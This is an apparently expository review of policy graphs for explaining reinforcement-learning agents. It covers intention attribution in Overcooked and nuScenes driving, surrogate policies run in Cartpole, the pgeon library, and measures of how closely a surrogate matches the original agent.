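A graph can contain infinitely many paths because the agent can revisit states, so the algorithm works backwards from the goal. It first sets every intention value to zero. For each state in S_d, it adds the probability of the desired action to that state's value, then passes this amount, multiplied by the transition probability, back to every state that leads there. It adds the amount each of those states receives to that state's value and passes it further back in the same way. The algorithm stops following a route when the amount falls to a threshold ε, usually 0.0001. It never passes anything back through a transition that fulfils the desire, because the total would then measure how many times the agent fulfils the desire and could exceed 1.

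Suppose s₂ has a loop, so that when the cook doesn't interact, it stays there instead of failing. The algorithm adds 0.9, then 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009. The next amount, 0.00009, is below the threshold, so the value ends up at 0.9999. The exact answer is 1, because this cook is certain to deliver the soup eventually.

The threshold probably affects the results a great deal, as well as the computing time. A cook that repeatedly delivers soup will eventually deliver soup from almost any state it visits. Without the threshold, its intention value for delivering soup would be close to 1 in nearly every state, even when it has just put down an onion. The threshold prevents this by cutting off long routes. In the cramped single-pot kitchen, one trained agent's graph without partner predicates had an average entropy of 2.13 bits per step. An average step therefore multiplies a path's probability by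 about 0.23, and a typical path falls below 0.0001 after about seven steps. So an intention value is closer to the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire soon, where "soon" depends on ε and on how predictable the steps are. This makes the values more useful for explaining the current action, but values from graphs with different entropies aren't strictly comparable.

### When a value counts as an intention

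A value of 0.05 is weak evidence that the agent intends to deliver soup. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore let the user set a *commitment threshold* C, and they attribute an intention to the agent only in states where the value is at least C. In the example, s₁ and s₂ both meet the threshold at C = 0.5, but only s₂ does at C = 0.8.

They then measure two things. The *attributed intention probability* is the share of steps at which one can attribute the intention, and the *expected intention* is the average intention value over those steps:

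attributed = Σ P(s)

expected = Σ P(s) · I_d(s) / Σ P(s)

Here the sums run over states with I_d(s) ≥ C. Suppose the cook spends 10% of its steps in s₁, 8% in s₂, and the rest in states with values below 0.5.

| | C = 0.5 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| States that count as intentional | s₁ and s₂ | s₂ |
| Attributed intention probability | 18% | 8% |
| Expected intention | 80% | 90% |

Raising the threshold reduces the number of the agent's steps that can be explained but makes the explanations more dependable. To summarise several desires, the researchers take the highest intention value in each state. This is a cautious estimate, because the probability of fulfilling at least one desire can be higher than that of fulfilling the most likely one.

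They describe the expected intention as the probability that an attributed intention will be fulfilled. But both measures are calculated from the graph, and nobody counts how often the agent fulfils the desire in new episodes. An expected intention of 90% is therefore the graph's prediction, and errors in its world model will distort it. The expected intention also can't be lower than C, because it is an average of values that are all at least C, so 60% would be unimpressive at C = 0.5.

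### The Overcooked results

With C at 0.5 and no predicates about the partner, the best result came from a kitchen in which only one cook could reach the onions and dishes, and only the other could reach the pots and the service counter. The agent on the pot side had an attributed intention at 77% of its steps, with an expected intention of 91%. Its partner had none because it could not reach a pot or the service counter. Explaining the partner would require adding desires such as putting an onion on the shared counter.

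In the cramped kitchen, the measures showed that each pair had divided the work, with one cook mostly filling the pot and the other mostly delivering soup. The expected intentions were very high, but the cooks that delivered soup had an attributed intention at only about 15% of their steps. The researchers say these cooks seem idle most of the time. The cut-off at ε probably also contributes to the low percentage.

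The agent that acted at random also had a high expected intention, because in a few states even random moves soon fulfill a desire. Only its attributed intention probability, which was below 0.1%, indicated that it was acting at random. A high intention value in a single state is therefore weak evidence that the agent is pursuing anything, so one has to read the two measures together.

One can also plot the intention values over an episode and look for stretches that need explaining. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did this for the agent trained with the human imitation, this time on the pot side of the divided kitchen with shared counters. Around steps 200 to 280 the agent had no intention. Both pots were full of soup and it needed a dish, but its partner kept passing onions. From about step 300 it held soup next to the service counter but didn't deliver it, and alternated between interacting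 with an onion on the counter in front of it and turning to face another way. This state had never occurred in the log. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to clear onions off the counter but had never had to do so while holding soup. The plot led them to a fault that a developer could fix with more training.

### Asking about intentions

With intention values in the graph, users can ask what the agent intends to do, how it will do it, and why it takes a particular action. To answer "what", the algorithm returns every desire whose intention value is at least C.

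There are two algorithms for answering "how" questions. One repeatedly moves to the successor with the highest intention value until the agent can fulfil the desire. In one state in the cramped kitchen, for example, the agent holds a dish in front of a finished pot, and its intention value for delivering soup is 0.82. The plan is to interact, which picks up the soup, then move right, move down and interact again. The intention values after the first three actions are 0.82, 0.89 and 1.0. The algorithm also lists the predicates that change at each step, such as the agent's held item changing from a dish to soup.

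The plan is optimistic because the algorithm ignores how likely each successor is, so the best next state may depend on a partner doing something unusual. The other algorithm therefore samples successors according to their probabilities and records whether each run reaches a state where the agent can fulfil the desire or falls below C on the way.

"Why this action?" takes more arithmetic. For each attributed intention, the algorithm calculates how much the action is expected to change the intention value:

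Σ P(s′|s,a) · I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

If the result is positive, the algorithm answers that the action furthers the intention. If not, the action may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, so the algorithm also reports the probability that the value won't fall and the average value in those cases. If neither is favorable for any desire, the action counts as unintentional.

The expected change in intention value gives the weakest support to the actions of the most consistent agents. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, its intention value there is already an average over the results of that action, so the expected change is zero. For example, two cooks in s₁ might both have an intention value of 0.72. Cook A moves towards the counter 80% of the time and always gets there, so the move raises its value to 0.9, an increase of 0.18. Cook B always moves towards the counter,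 but its partner blocks it 20% of the time, and it then fails. Its expected value after moving is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the expected change is zero. Only the gamble figures show that cook B's move makes sense, because 80% of the time it raises the value to 0.9.

This may explain why some of the published answers look so weak. In the state with the finished pot, the reason given for interacting is a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. Picking up the soup is obviously right, but the agent was already so likely to do it that doing it adds almost nothing.

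### Intentions in city traffic

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to recordings of real driving. They used 830 scenes from nuScenes, a public data set of city driving, after removing scenes with faulty position data. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and contains 40 frames. They call the recorded car an autonomous vehicle, but they also refer to its driver. The method requires only the log, so it works whether a person or a trained policy drove the car, but the results describe how this car was driven and may not describe a trained policy.

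The data set doesn't label the car's actions. The researchers derived them from speed, acceleration and steering, using thresholds to define actions such as "brake", "gas" and "turn left". They described each state with eleven predicates:

- four for the car's speed, steering, position relative to the lane, and progress along the road
- one for what it will do at the next intersection
- six for what is ahead: a stop or yield area, a crosswalk, a traffic light, pedestrians, two-wheeled vehicles, and other objects

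These allow 122,880 combinations, and the log has about 33,000 frames.

The hypothesised desires fall into two groups. The nine safe ones are to keep in lane, turn left, turn right, change lane to the left, change lane to the right, and stop or brake for traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians at a crosswalk and pedestrians elsewhere. The four unsafe ones are to ignore a stop sign, ignore two-wheeled vehicles, ignore pedestrians at low speed and ignore pedestrians at higher speed. Each desire can have several suitable actions. The results below are for C = 0.5.

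| Desires | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |

Montese and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the car's behaviour is interpretable. The figures support this, but for most of the explained steps the explanation is simply that the car is driving along its lane. Lane keeping was the only desire with a high attributed probability. It applies when the car is moving forward in its lane without planning to turn, and the car can fulfil it by going straight, accelerating or braking.

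The table also shows that safe and unsafe intentions overlap. If they never occurred together, the probability for any desire would be 75.4 + 6.2 = 81.6%. The actual figure is 75.7%, so in nearly all the states with an unsafe intention, the car also had a safe one. This can happen because a car approaching a stop sign fulfils the desire to ignore it in any frame in which it moves without braking, and frames are half a second apart. If the car rolls forward for half a second and then brakes, it can fulfil both "ignore" and "approach". Ignoring a stop sign was the most common unsafe intention, attributed 3.2% of the time with an expected intention of 90.2%. These figures don't show that the car ran 90% of the stop signs it came to, or even that it ran any. Testing for that would require a desire defined over the whole approach, such as passing the sign without ever having stopped.

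Some of the values for individual desires are uncertain. The text gives the same expected intention, 83.6%, for stop signs, traffic lights and pedestrians at a crosswalk. A separate table of daytime scenes also gives 83.6% for stop signs, which makes sense because the night scenes contributed no stop-sign intentions. Nothing similar supports the other two values, and three different desires are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percent, so one of the numbers may have been copied by mistake.

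The crosswalk intention was rare, with an attributed probability of 1.0%. The researchers suggest that when the car doesn't slow down, it may be steering around the pedestrians, or the pedestrians may be outside its lane or may be police officers directing traffic. The single yes-or-no predicate for pedestrians can't distinguish these cases from a dangerous one. The intentions to ignore pedestrians were also rare, with expected values of 85.5% at higher speeds and 78.9% at low speed.

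Traffic lights are a more basic problem, because the data set's map records where the lights are but not their colour. Montese and colleagues treated every light as red, so when the car fails to brake, the graph doesn't show whether it ran a red light or the light was green. They think green lights are the more likely explanation.

The researchers built separate graphs for different conditions. Rain made little difference. The most surprising result was that at night the car had no intention either to approach a stop sign or to ignore one.

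| | Attributed, day | Expected, day | Attributed, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach stop sign | 2.6% | 83.6% | 0 |
| Ignore stop sign | 3.6% | 90.1% | 0 |

The researchers suggest three possible causes: the car's vision system, wrong labels in the data, or night routes in areas without stop signs. By definition, both desires apply in exactly those states where the car is moving near a stop sign and no traffic light is relevant. Every action there either counts as braking or stopping or doesn't, so the probabilities of the two desires add up to 1 and at least one is 0.5 or more. The method would therefore have attributed an intention in any such state in the night log. It attributed none, so no such state was recorded at night. The predicates depend heavily on the map, so poor night vision seems an unlikely cause. Routes without stop signs, or gaps in the map, are more likely. Either way,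 the result concerns the data set and doesn't show that the car behaves differently around stop signs after dark.

The researchers traced another anomaly to the map with more certainty. In one scene, the car joins a main road and has started moving into the middle-left lane when another car cuts in from the left without signalling. The car brakes, waits and then completes the lane change. The intention to change lane to the left appeared later in the plot of intention values than the manoeuvre did in the recording. The map was missing part of a lane divider, so the discretiser had put the car in the wrong position relative to its lane.

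The same scene shows what happens when a desire is missing from the list. At frame 14, just before the other car cuts in, the intention value for lane keeping was 0.993. At frame 20, with the car almost at a standstill, the only answer to "what" was a lane change to the right, at 0.589. When the researchers asked why the car would brake, the answer was a 0.2 probability of increasing the intention to change lane to the left by 0.008. Anyone watching would say the car braked to avoid a crash, but avoiding a crash wasn't among the thirteen desires, so the algorithm couldn't give that reason. Montese and colleagues reach the same conclusion and plan to add such desires.

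### What the agent wants and what the world allows

An intention value, like every edge of the graph, combines the agent's choices with the world's responses. A low value can mean that the agent rarely tries, or that it tries and something prevents it from succeeding. In Overcooked, the obstacle is often the agent's partner. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, describe a cook that spends 80% of its time waiting for onions from its partner. The cook has few attributed intentions, but its own choices aren't the main reason.

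In another of their examples, a cook in the cramped kitchen holds a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, with its partner to the southwest, near the dishes. The cook's intention value for delivering soup is only 0.505. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that the partner often picks up a dish at this point. The partner can't put the dish down or cook, so the first cook often leaves the soup for the partner to deliver. The researchers say this happens 49.5% of the time, though some of that figure may come from long routes that the threshold ε cut off. The value alone doesn't show whether the cook lacked the desire to deliver soup or was making room for its partner.

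Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, proposes a second number to separate the two causes. The *potential intention* of a desire is the highest intention value the agent could reach if it could choose all its actions until it fulfilled the desire. In place of the agent's recorded choices, one uses the best possible choices, while the world model stays the same. Outside S_d, this amounts to

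PI_d(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) · PI_d(s′)

and inside S_d the value is 1, because the agent can simply take the desired action.

Cooks A and B both have an intention value of 0.72 in s₁, but cook A can always reach the counter, while cook B's partner blocks the counter 20% of the time.

| | Intention value | Potential intention |
|---|---|---|
| Cook A | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| Cook B | 0.72 | 0.8 |

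Cook A could be certain of delivering the soup but falls well short because of its own choices. Cook B achieves 90% of what is possible for it, and loses the remaining 10% only because it doesn't always interact when it reaches the counter. A designer would retrain cook A, but would help cook B more by changing its partner or the kitchen than by retraining it.

Montese wants to use the comparison to work out an agent's priorities. In the driving scene, for example, the car braked when it could have continued changing lanes, which suggests that safety came first. She also plans to map how intentions affect one another, since pursuing one may help, hinder or have no effect on another. The paper is a three-page outline of a doctoral project and reports no experiments, so nobody has yet shown how well potential intentions work on real logs.

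The definition has two likely problems. It has no deadline, so a cook that only has to wait for onions may have a potential intention close to 1, even if it waits for most of the episode. The best possible choices are also limited to actions in the log. The cook that never reached a pot with an onion had everything it needed to make soup in its half of the kitchen. But its log has no example of it making soup, so its potential intention would be zero, as if the kitchen had made the task impossible.

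## Running the policy graph as an agent

Answers from a policy graph can sound sensible and still be wrong about the agent. Hayes and Shah compared their robots' explanations with sentences written by human experts, but that method requires experts and mainly tests whether the explanations make sense to people. Climent and colleagues wanted an automatic check, so they let the graph choose the actions in Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, and compared the results with the original agent's.

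### The control loop

A surrogate agent built from a policy graph repeats five steps:

1. The agent receives the raw state from the environment.
2. The discretiser turns the raw state into predicate values.
3. The agent looks up the node with those values.
4. It picks one of the actions recorded at that node.
5. The environment responds to the action with a new raw state.

This loop uses only the action probabilities P(a|s), not the world model, because the surrogate copies what the original agent did and doesn't plan ahead.

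The surrogate can pick its action in two ways. A *greedy surrogate* always takes the action with the highest P(a|s). A *stochastic surrogate* samples its action from P(a|s). For example, the Overcooked cook holding a dish at the onion dispenser moved right in 80% of its recordings and interacted, to no effect, in the other 20%. The greedy surrogate always moves right here, while the stochastic one takes each action as often as the original did.

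Domenech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, built both greedy and stochastic surrogates for Overcooked. They point out that a single action per state is easier to read than a set of probabilities. The stochastic version keeps more of the original's behaviour, which matters if the original acts partly at random or if the discretiser has merged situations that the original treats differently. If the cook's choice really is random, with a 20% chance of interacting, the stochastic surrogate sometimes interacts too, but it picks the same action as the original only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80% for the greedy one, which never interacts.

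Dropping the rarer action helps here because it removes a pointless move, but it can also hurt. Suppose the cook had interacted 28 times out of 50 and moved right 22 times. The original agent would leave the dispenser after a little over two steps on average. The greedy surrogate would keep interacting until something else changed the state, such as its partner walking past. Greedy surrogates outscored the original agents in some Overcooked kitchens and failed in another.

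### States that never occurred in the log

A surrogate finds its own way through the environment, so it can reach states that the original never visited during recording. The graph has no node for them. Domenech i Vila and colleagues handle this with a rule based on the number of predicates whose values differ:

- If the log contains the current state, use its action probabilities.
- If it doesn't, but contains a state that differs in at most one predicate, use the probabilities of that state.
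- Otherwise, choose among all the actions at random, with equal probability.

The cook at the onion dispenser is an example of the first case, and the cook at the dish pile is an example of the second. That second cook's state isn't in the log, so the greedy surrogate uses "left" from the state that differs only in the direction of the dishes.

Borrowing an action in this way works only if the differing predicate doesn't affect which action is right. Suppose a cook holding an onion faces a pot of finished soup, and the log contains only the same state with a dish instead of the onion. The right action with a dish is to interact, which picks up the soup, but interacting with an onion does nothing because the pot is full. The rule counts all predicates equally, so it gives this difference no more weight than, say, the partner standing to the south instead of the southwest.

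For the third case, suppose a cook holds soup and faces the service counter, but the closest recorded state differs in two predicates. The surrogate picks uniformly at random from six actions, so it delivers the soup with a probability of one in six. It is four times as likely to turn or walk away, because four of the actions are moves.

A limit of one predicate allows few matches. With the ten Overcooked predicates, only 48 of more than 37 million possible combinations differ from a given state in exactly one value. Moving one square usually changes several predicates at once. When the cook steps right from the onion dispenser and its partner stands still, the directions to the onions, the pot, the nearest soup and the partner all change. With four differences, the state one step away is too far to use. The rule is most useful when the cook stands on a familiar square and something else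 is new, such as what its partner is holding. It also doesn't specify which state to use when several are close enough, even though their actions may differ.

Tormos and colleagues describe a simpler version in which the surrogate uses the node most similar to the current state. Without a distance limit, it never has to act at random, but it may copy an action from a state that has little in common with the current one.

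Domenech i Vila and colleagues describe the surrogate as transparent because one can examine its behaviour at any step by querying the graph. This is fully true only of recorded states, where the explanation is that the original agent usually did the same thing in the same discretised state. In the second case, the explanation is an analogy, because the original agent never faced this state and nobody knows whether it would have treated the two states alike. In the third case, one can explain that the surrogate acted at random because it had no data, but not why it moved up rather than down. Anyone who claims that a surrogate's actions are all explained should therefore log which of the three cases applied at each step and report how often each occurred.

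### The Cartpole study

A Cartpole run fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track, and succeeds if neither happens within 200 steps. Climent and colleagues trained agents for this task using deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the future reward of each action. They wanted agents of varying quality, so they trained 15 at each of seven training lengths, from 10,000 to 70,000 steps. They built a separate policy graph for each of these 105 original agents.

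The final graphs used twelve predicates, including "stuck left" and "stuck right". The surrogate was greedy, and it searched for similar states when a state was missing from the graph. The version with ten predicates had failed, and the researchers concluded from this that human judgement of the explanations may not be enough for complex systems.

The surrogate receives a few predicates where the network receives four precise numbers, so the researchers expected many of its individual actions to differ from the original's. They therefore also tested whether the two policies were compatible, using a hybrid that chose at random, at every step, whether the original or the surrogate would pick the action. They reasoned that if the surrogate follows the same general strategy, its actions shouldn't disturb the original much, and the original can correct any small deviations. For comparison, they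 ran a second hybrid that mixed the original with random actions, and an agent that only acted at random.

| Who picks the action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 78.65% |
| Surrogate | 78.16% |
| Original or surrogate | 72.95% |
| Original or random choice | 5.54% |
| Random choice | 0% |

The surrogate was almost exactly as successful as the original. The fourth line shows that this was hard to achieve. Cartpole has only two actions, so a random choice agrees with the original half the time, and the second hybrid takes the original's action on 75% of steps, yet it almost always fails. The surrogate must either agree with the original more often than that or disagree mostly where disagreeing does little harm.

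The first hybrid performed well, but worse than either policy alone, which suggests that the two are not fully interchangeable. Its failure rate was 27%, compared with about 21% for the original. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a hybrid of the original and an independently trained agent. Any competent controller pushes the cart in roughly the direction in which the pole is falling, so the original might mix just as well with a controller that had nothing to do with it. Without that comparison, the result shows that the surrogate's actions are compatible with the original's, but not that the surrogate imitates it.

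The surrogate also failed at different times. It often failed between about steps 25 and 50, while the original and the first hybrid had very similar distributions of failures. Climent and colleagues attribute the early failures to the simplified states, which make it harder to recover when the pole is far from the centre. The predicates do look too coarse to guide recovery. A pole leaning 1 degree to the left and moving slowly further left counts as "falling left", and so does one leaning 11 degrees and moving fast. Since the surrogate failed more often than the original early on but about as often overall, it must have failed less often later, so it would mislead someone trying to find out when the original drops the pole.

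The original agent's failures formed two groups. Most happened when the cart had moved little, and these occurred throughout the runs. The rest happened when it had moved more, and only after step 100. The surrogate's failures showed the same patterns in a much simpler form.

The overall success rates are close partly because differences between training lengths cancel out. For originals with 10,000 to 40,000 training steps, the surrogates succeeded more than 80% of the time, although the originals never reached 80% at any length. Climent and colleagues read this as a sign that the graph generalises well. But a surrogate that does better than its original is also failing to reproduce some of the original's mistakes, perhaps because taking the most common action filters out occasional errors. Since the surrogates did slightly worse overall, they must on average have done worse than the originals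 at the longer training lengths, assuming each length contributed the same number of runs.

The researchers then ran all the policies on the same random scenarios and compared how much the cart and pole moved in each. They used Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means two policies rank the scenarios from most to least movement in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

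| Policies compared | Cart movement | Pole velocity and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Original and surrogate | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Original and first hybrid | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Surrogate and first hybrid | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Cart movement is the most direct result of the agent's actions, and it was only weakly correlated between the original and the surrogate. The squared correlation is about 0.07, so the ranking under one policy accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ranking under the other. All the correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this only means they are unlikely to be zero. The correlation for the pole was higher, but it is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Both policies started each scenario from the same position and had to keep the pole upright, which would probably make the pole's movements somewhat similar under any two good controllers.

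So the surrogate did the task about as well as the original, but often did it differently. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph roughly explains the agent's general strategy but may not explain precisely what the agent does in every run.

### When the surrogate takes over

While the original agent chooses the actions, the graph only summarises its past behaviour. If the surrogate replaces the agent, the graph causes the actions. The statement "the cook moved right because that is the most common action at this node" is then exactly true, and anyone can check it by looking at the node. Editing the graph also changes the surrogate's behaviour, though not the original agent's. Deleting "interact" at the onion dispenser would stop a stochastic surrogate from ever choosing it there, and would change nothing else except in unrecorded states that borrow from this node.

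The exact explanation covers only the step from the discretised state to the action. It doesn't explain why the original agent usually moved right, and the surrogate moves right only because the original usually did. It also doesn't cover the discretiser. In Overcooked, part of the surrogate's skill comes from the discretiser's route planner, though this is ordinary code that people can inspect. If a neural network supplied the predicates, for example by detecting pedestrians in camera images, part of the surrogate would be opaque again.

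The intention values also need recalculating, because the original agent's values don't correctly explain the surrogate's behaviour. The cook that moves towards the service counter 80% of the time and then delivers its soup 90% of the time has an intention value of 0.72. Its greedy surrogate takes both actions every time, so its value is 1 if nothing gets in its way.

The operator gets an exact explanation but loses whatever the original could do that the graph doesn't capture, such as reacting to how far the pole leans in Cartpole. The original network also computes an action for every possible input, and some of its actions in new situations may be good. The graph has only the states in the log and the rule for borrowing between them.

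### What deployment would need

The discretiser has to run fast enough to keep up with the agent as it acts. In Cartpole this takes a few comparisons between numbers, and in Overcooked the game supplies the exact position of every object. Real environments are much harder. In their driving study, Montese and colleagues used the graph only to explain a car's recorded behaviour, so they could take the predicates from human annotations and a detailed map. A surrogate driver would have to detect pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones itself. It would also need a separate navigation system for the predicate that describes what the car will do at the next intersection.

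Errors in the predicates would also have worse consequences. In one scene, the intention values were late because the map lacked part of a lane divider. A surrogate driving there would have chosen its actions from the wrong node. The map also omits the colour of traffic lights, so the same node covers red and green lights. A greedy surrogate would take the same action at both, and a stochastic one would brake or drive on at random, with the same probabilities for either colour.

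The actions also need translating back, because a label such as "accelerate and turn right" doesn't specify how far to turn the steering wheel. And at 50 km/h, a car covers about 7 metres in the half second between two frames of the data set.

Deployment also requires a safe response to unknown states. A random move wastes a few steps for a cook in a video game but could cause a crash in a car. Copying the action from a similar state could be just as dangerous. "Pedestrian ahead: yes" and "pedestrian ahead: no" differ in only one predicate, so under the Overcooked rule, a car that meets a pedestrian in an unrecorded state might do what it did on an empty road. Nobody has proposed this rule for cars, but the example shows that a distance measure must account for what the predicates mean. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that such a measure could also improve explanations.

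The surrogate can also hand control to something more capable. In a test where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, Mern and colleagues let their surrogate tree choose the first actions and the original policy complete the episode. This keeps the original policy's skill where the surrogate has no data, but it makes actions opaque again in the unusual situations that people most want explained. Stopping and calling a person is safer in some tasks, but it isn't possible in Cartpole, where the agent must push one way or the other.

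The graph also needs updating, because it doesn't learn and its probabilities describe one agent in one environment with one partner. The world model helps detect changes, even though the control loop doesn't use it. If "interact" used to deliver the soup 95% of the time and now does so 60% of the time, something has changed. A growing share of steps in unrecorded states is another warning sign.

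Rebuilding the graph requires new behaviour to copy. A log of the surrogate's own run can correct the world model, but it can't provide that behaviour. A greedy surrogate always takes its usual action in each recorded state, so its log would only repeat the choices already in the graph. The operator therefore needs to keep the original agent, retrain it for the new conditions and record it again.

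### pgeon and the uses so far

The pgeon library, documented at version 1.0.1 on PyPI's *pgeon / pgeon-xai* page, can build a policy graph and convert it into a working policy. The user supplies a simulated environment and a trained agent, and has to write a good discretiser. One command runs the agent for a chosen number of episodes and builds the graph. Another turns the graph into a greedy or stochastic policy, which takes an observation and returns an action. The library can also draw the graph and generate answers to the three basic questions.

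Tormos and colleagues demonstrated the library on Overcooked, with surrogates of agents trained some by reinforcement learning and others by imitation. A web page shows the kitchen next to the graph, with the current node in red and the possible actions leading away from it. A viewer can watch the surrogate act and see which part of the graph each action came from.

Researchers have run policy graphs as agents in Cartpole and Overcooked, mainly to test the explanations. Wider uses are still proposals. Tormos, Abalos and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Graphs in Action*, suggest that surrogates could make it easier to introduce opaque agents into workplaces and other settings where people and machines work together, and help people trust them. Their demonstrations cover two environments. Domenech i Vila and colleagues propose building graphs of opponents in competitive games such as StarCraft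 II, so that an agent could adapt to a rival's strategy. Montese and colleagues have not yet tested whether the driving graph's explanations affect people's trust, but they plan a study with non-experts.

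## Measuring how closely a surrogate matches the agent

The Cartpole surrogate succeeded almost as often as the original agent, but the two moved the cart quite differently. How well a surrogate matches its agent therefore depends on whether one compares single actions, whole runs, returns, the states visited or the predicted consequences of actions.

### Agreement on actions

Let π be the original's policy and π̂ the surrogate's. One estimates the share of matching actions, the simplest measure of fidelity, from N recorded steps:

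agreement = (1/N) · Σ 1[π̂(s_t) = a_t]

Here a_t is the action the original agent took at step t, and the bracket is 1 if the surrogate picks the same action and 0 if it doesn't. The steps should come from whole episodes that were not used for fitting. Neighbouring steps are often nearly identical, so a surrogate tested on single steps held out at random can score well just because it was fitted to the steps before and after them.

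The percentage also needs a baseline, such as the score of a surrogate that always takes the agent's most common action. For the careful soda-can robot, that score is already 80%. Agreement also understates the match when the agent acts partly at random: at the onion dispenser, the cook's stochastic surrogate has exactly the right probabilities but agrees with it only 68% of the time. If one can get the original's probabilities, it is fairer to compare them directly:

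distance in s = ½ · Σ |π(a|s) − π̂(a|s)|

where the sum runs over the actions. The distance is 0 for this stochastic surrogate and 0.2 for the greedy one, although the greedy one has the higher agreement.

A surrogate in control can reach states outside the log, so one can also run it and compute how often its actions match those the original agent would take in the states it visits. This requires access to the original, and an original with memory needs the whole history as input. The resulting score can still overstate how closely the surrogate matches the original. If a surrogate controlling a cook gets stuck in a corner where the original would also stand still, the two agree at every step there, even though the original would never have gone to that corner.

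### How small disagreements add up

If a surrogate agrees with the agent on 99% of steps and its disagreements are independent, it will disagree at least once in about 87% of full-length, 200-step Cartpole runs (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). This is only a rough guide, because real disagreements tend to cluster. For example, a surrogate that disagreed on every step of one episode in a hundred and nowhere else would also have 99% agreement.

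What a disagreement costs depends on the task. A cook that turns the wrong way loses a step or two, but a wrong push in Cartpole may bring the pole down. Imitation learning, the training of one agent to copy another, has a standard bound for the worst case. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, an episode has T steps, and the surrogate disagrees on an average share ε of steps in the states the original visits. Then

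extra cost ≤ T² · ε

The proof splits the episode at the first disagreement. Until then, the surrogate does exactly what the original would have done. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t, the disagreement rate at that step. After it, the surrogate may be in a state where its agreement was not measured, so we assume the maximum loss on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Summing over the episode gives a bound of T · Σ ε_t = T²ε. The square appears because a longer episode has both more chances for a first disagreement and more steps that can go wrong after it.

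The bound assumes a deterministic original agent, a fixed episode length and a known range of costs. ε must also be the true rate in new episodes, which can be much higher than the rate on the fitting data.

With 200 steps and 1% disagreement, the bound on the loss is 400, which is useless because the surrogate can't lose more than 200 in an episode of that length. The bound is useless whenever ε is 1/T or more, which is 0.5% for Cartpole and 0.25% for the 400 steps of Overcooked. At 0.1% disagreement, the Cartpole bound is 40, which rules out any larger loss. For comparison, if disagreements are independent at 1% and the surrogate fails completely from the first one onwards, it loses 114 of the 200 steps on average.

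A better bound exists for tasks that forgive mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the original takes over straight afterwards, and let ε′ be the disagreement rate in the states that the *surrogate* reaches. Then

extra cost ≤ u · T · ε′

Multiplying u = 5 by 200 steps and a 1% disagreement rate gives a bound of 10. This better bound is the main reason to measure agreement in the states the surrogate itself visits. One training method reduces compounding errors by collecting the original agent's choices in those states.

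### Return and states visited

One can avoid the bounds by running both agents and comparing what they earn. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the difference as

ΔR(T) = E[return of the original over T steps] − E[return of the surrogate over T steps]

so a positive value means that the surrogate earns less. They argue that the predicates needed to explain an action are also needed to choose it, so a loss of return suggests less reliable explanations. They treat a gain in return as a warning sign too.

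The published ΔR values seem to have the opposite sign from the formula. In the divided kitchen with shared counters, the agent trained with the human imitation had an average return of 107.99, and two of its surrogates have a ΔR of −107.99. It is far more likely that these surrogates earned nothing than that they earned twice as much as the original, as the formula implies. Some values also look rounded to whole percentages of the original's return. In the kitchen with two separate halves, the ΔR for one agent is −7.58 under all four discretisers, which is exactly 1% of the original's return of 757.71. The other values for the agent trained in the same way are whole percentages too, so differences of one percentage point or less between its discretisers mean little.

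A ΔR of zero doesn't show that the two agents earned their returns in the same way. For that, one can compare where they spend their time. If d(s) and d̂(s) are the shares of steps that the original and the surrogate spend in state s,

difference in states = ½ · Σ |d(s) − d̂(s)|

This difference is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two have no state in common. The careful soda-can robot spends 80% of its steps on a high charge and the robot that always searches spends 67%, so the difference is only 0.13, although the return falls from 160 to 118. Counting state-action pairs instead of states raises the difference to 0.33, because the careful robot never searches on a low charge.

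The difference in return can't exceed the number of steps times the range of average rewards times the difference in pairs. For the robots, this limit is 100 × 2.5 × 0.33, or about 83, and the actual loss in return is 42. The limit has no squared term, but using it requires running the surrogate.

The measure does not capture the order of visits or any differences between states that the discretiser merges. With millions of possible states, even two logs of the same agent will contain many different rare ones. Therefore, computing the difference between two halves of the original agent's log before scoring a surrogate gives the lowest score the surrogate can be expected to reach.

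### The likelihood of recorded runs

Another approach is to take a recorded run of the original and compute how probable it is under the surrogate. There are two versions, and they measure different things:

action log-likelihood = Σ log P(a_t|s_t)

full log-likelihood = Σ log P(a_t|s_t) + Σ log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

The action version evaluates only the policy. The full version also evaluates the world model, so it can be used for a policy graph but not for an ordinary tree.

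*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the action version to compare a language model before and after further training. It keeps the recorded histories fixed and adds up the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each action. It can leave out the environment's transition probabilities because both models act in the same environment, so those probabilities would cancel. They would not cancel in a comparison of two policy graphs with different discretisers, because the graphs have different world models.

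Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues name trajectory likelihood as one of their measures but give no formula. Elsewhere in the paper, they calculate the probability of a path as the product of P(s′,a|s), the full version. The Overcooked study of greedy and stochastic surrogates almost certainly used the full version too, because it reported better likelihoods for its smallest set of predicates and attributed them to a simpler description of the world.

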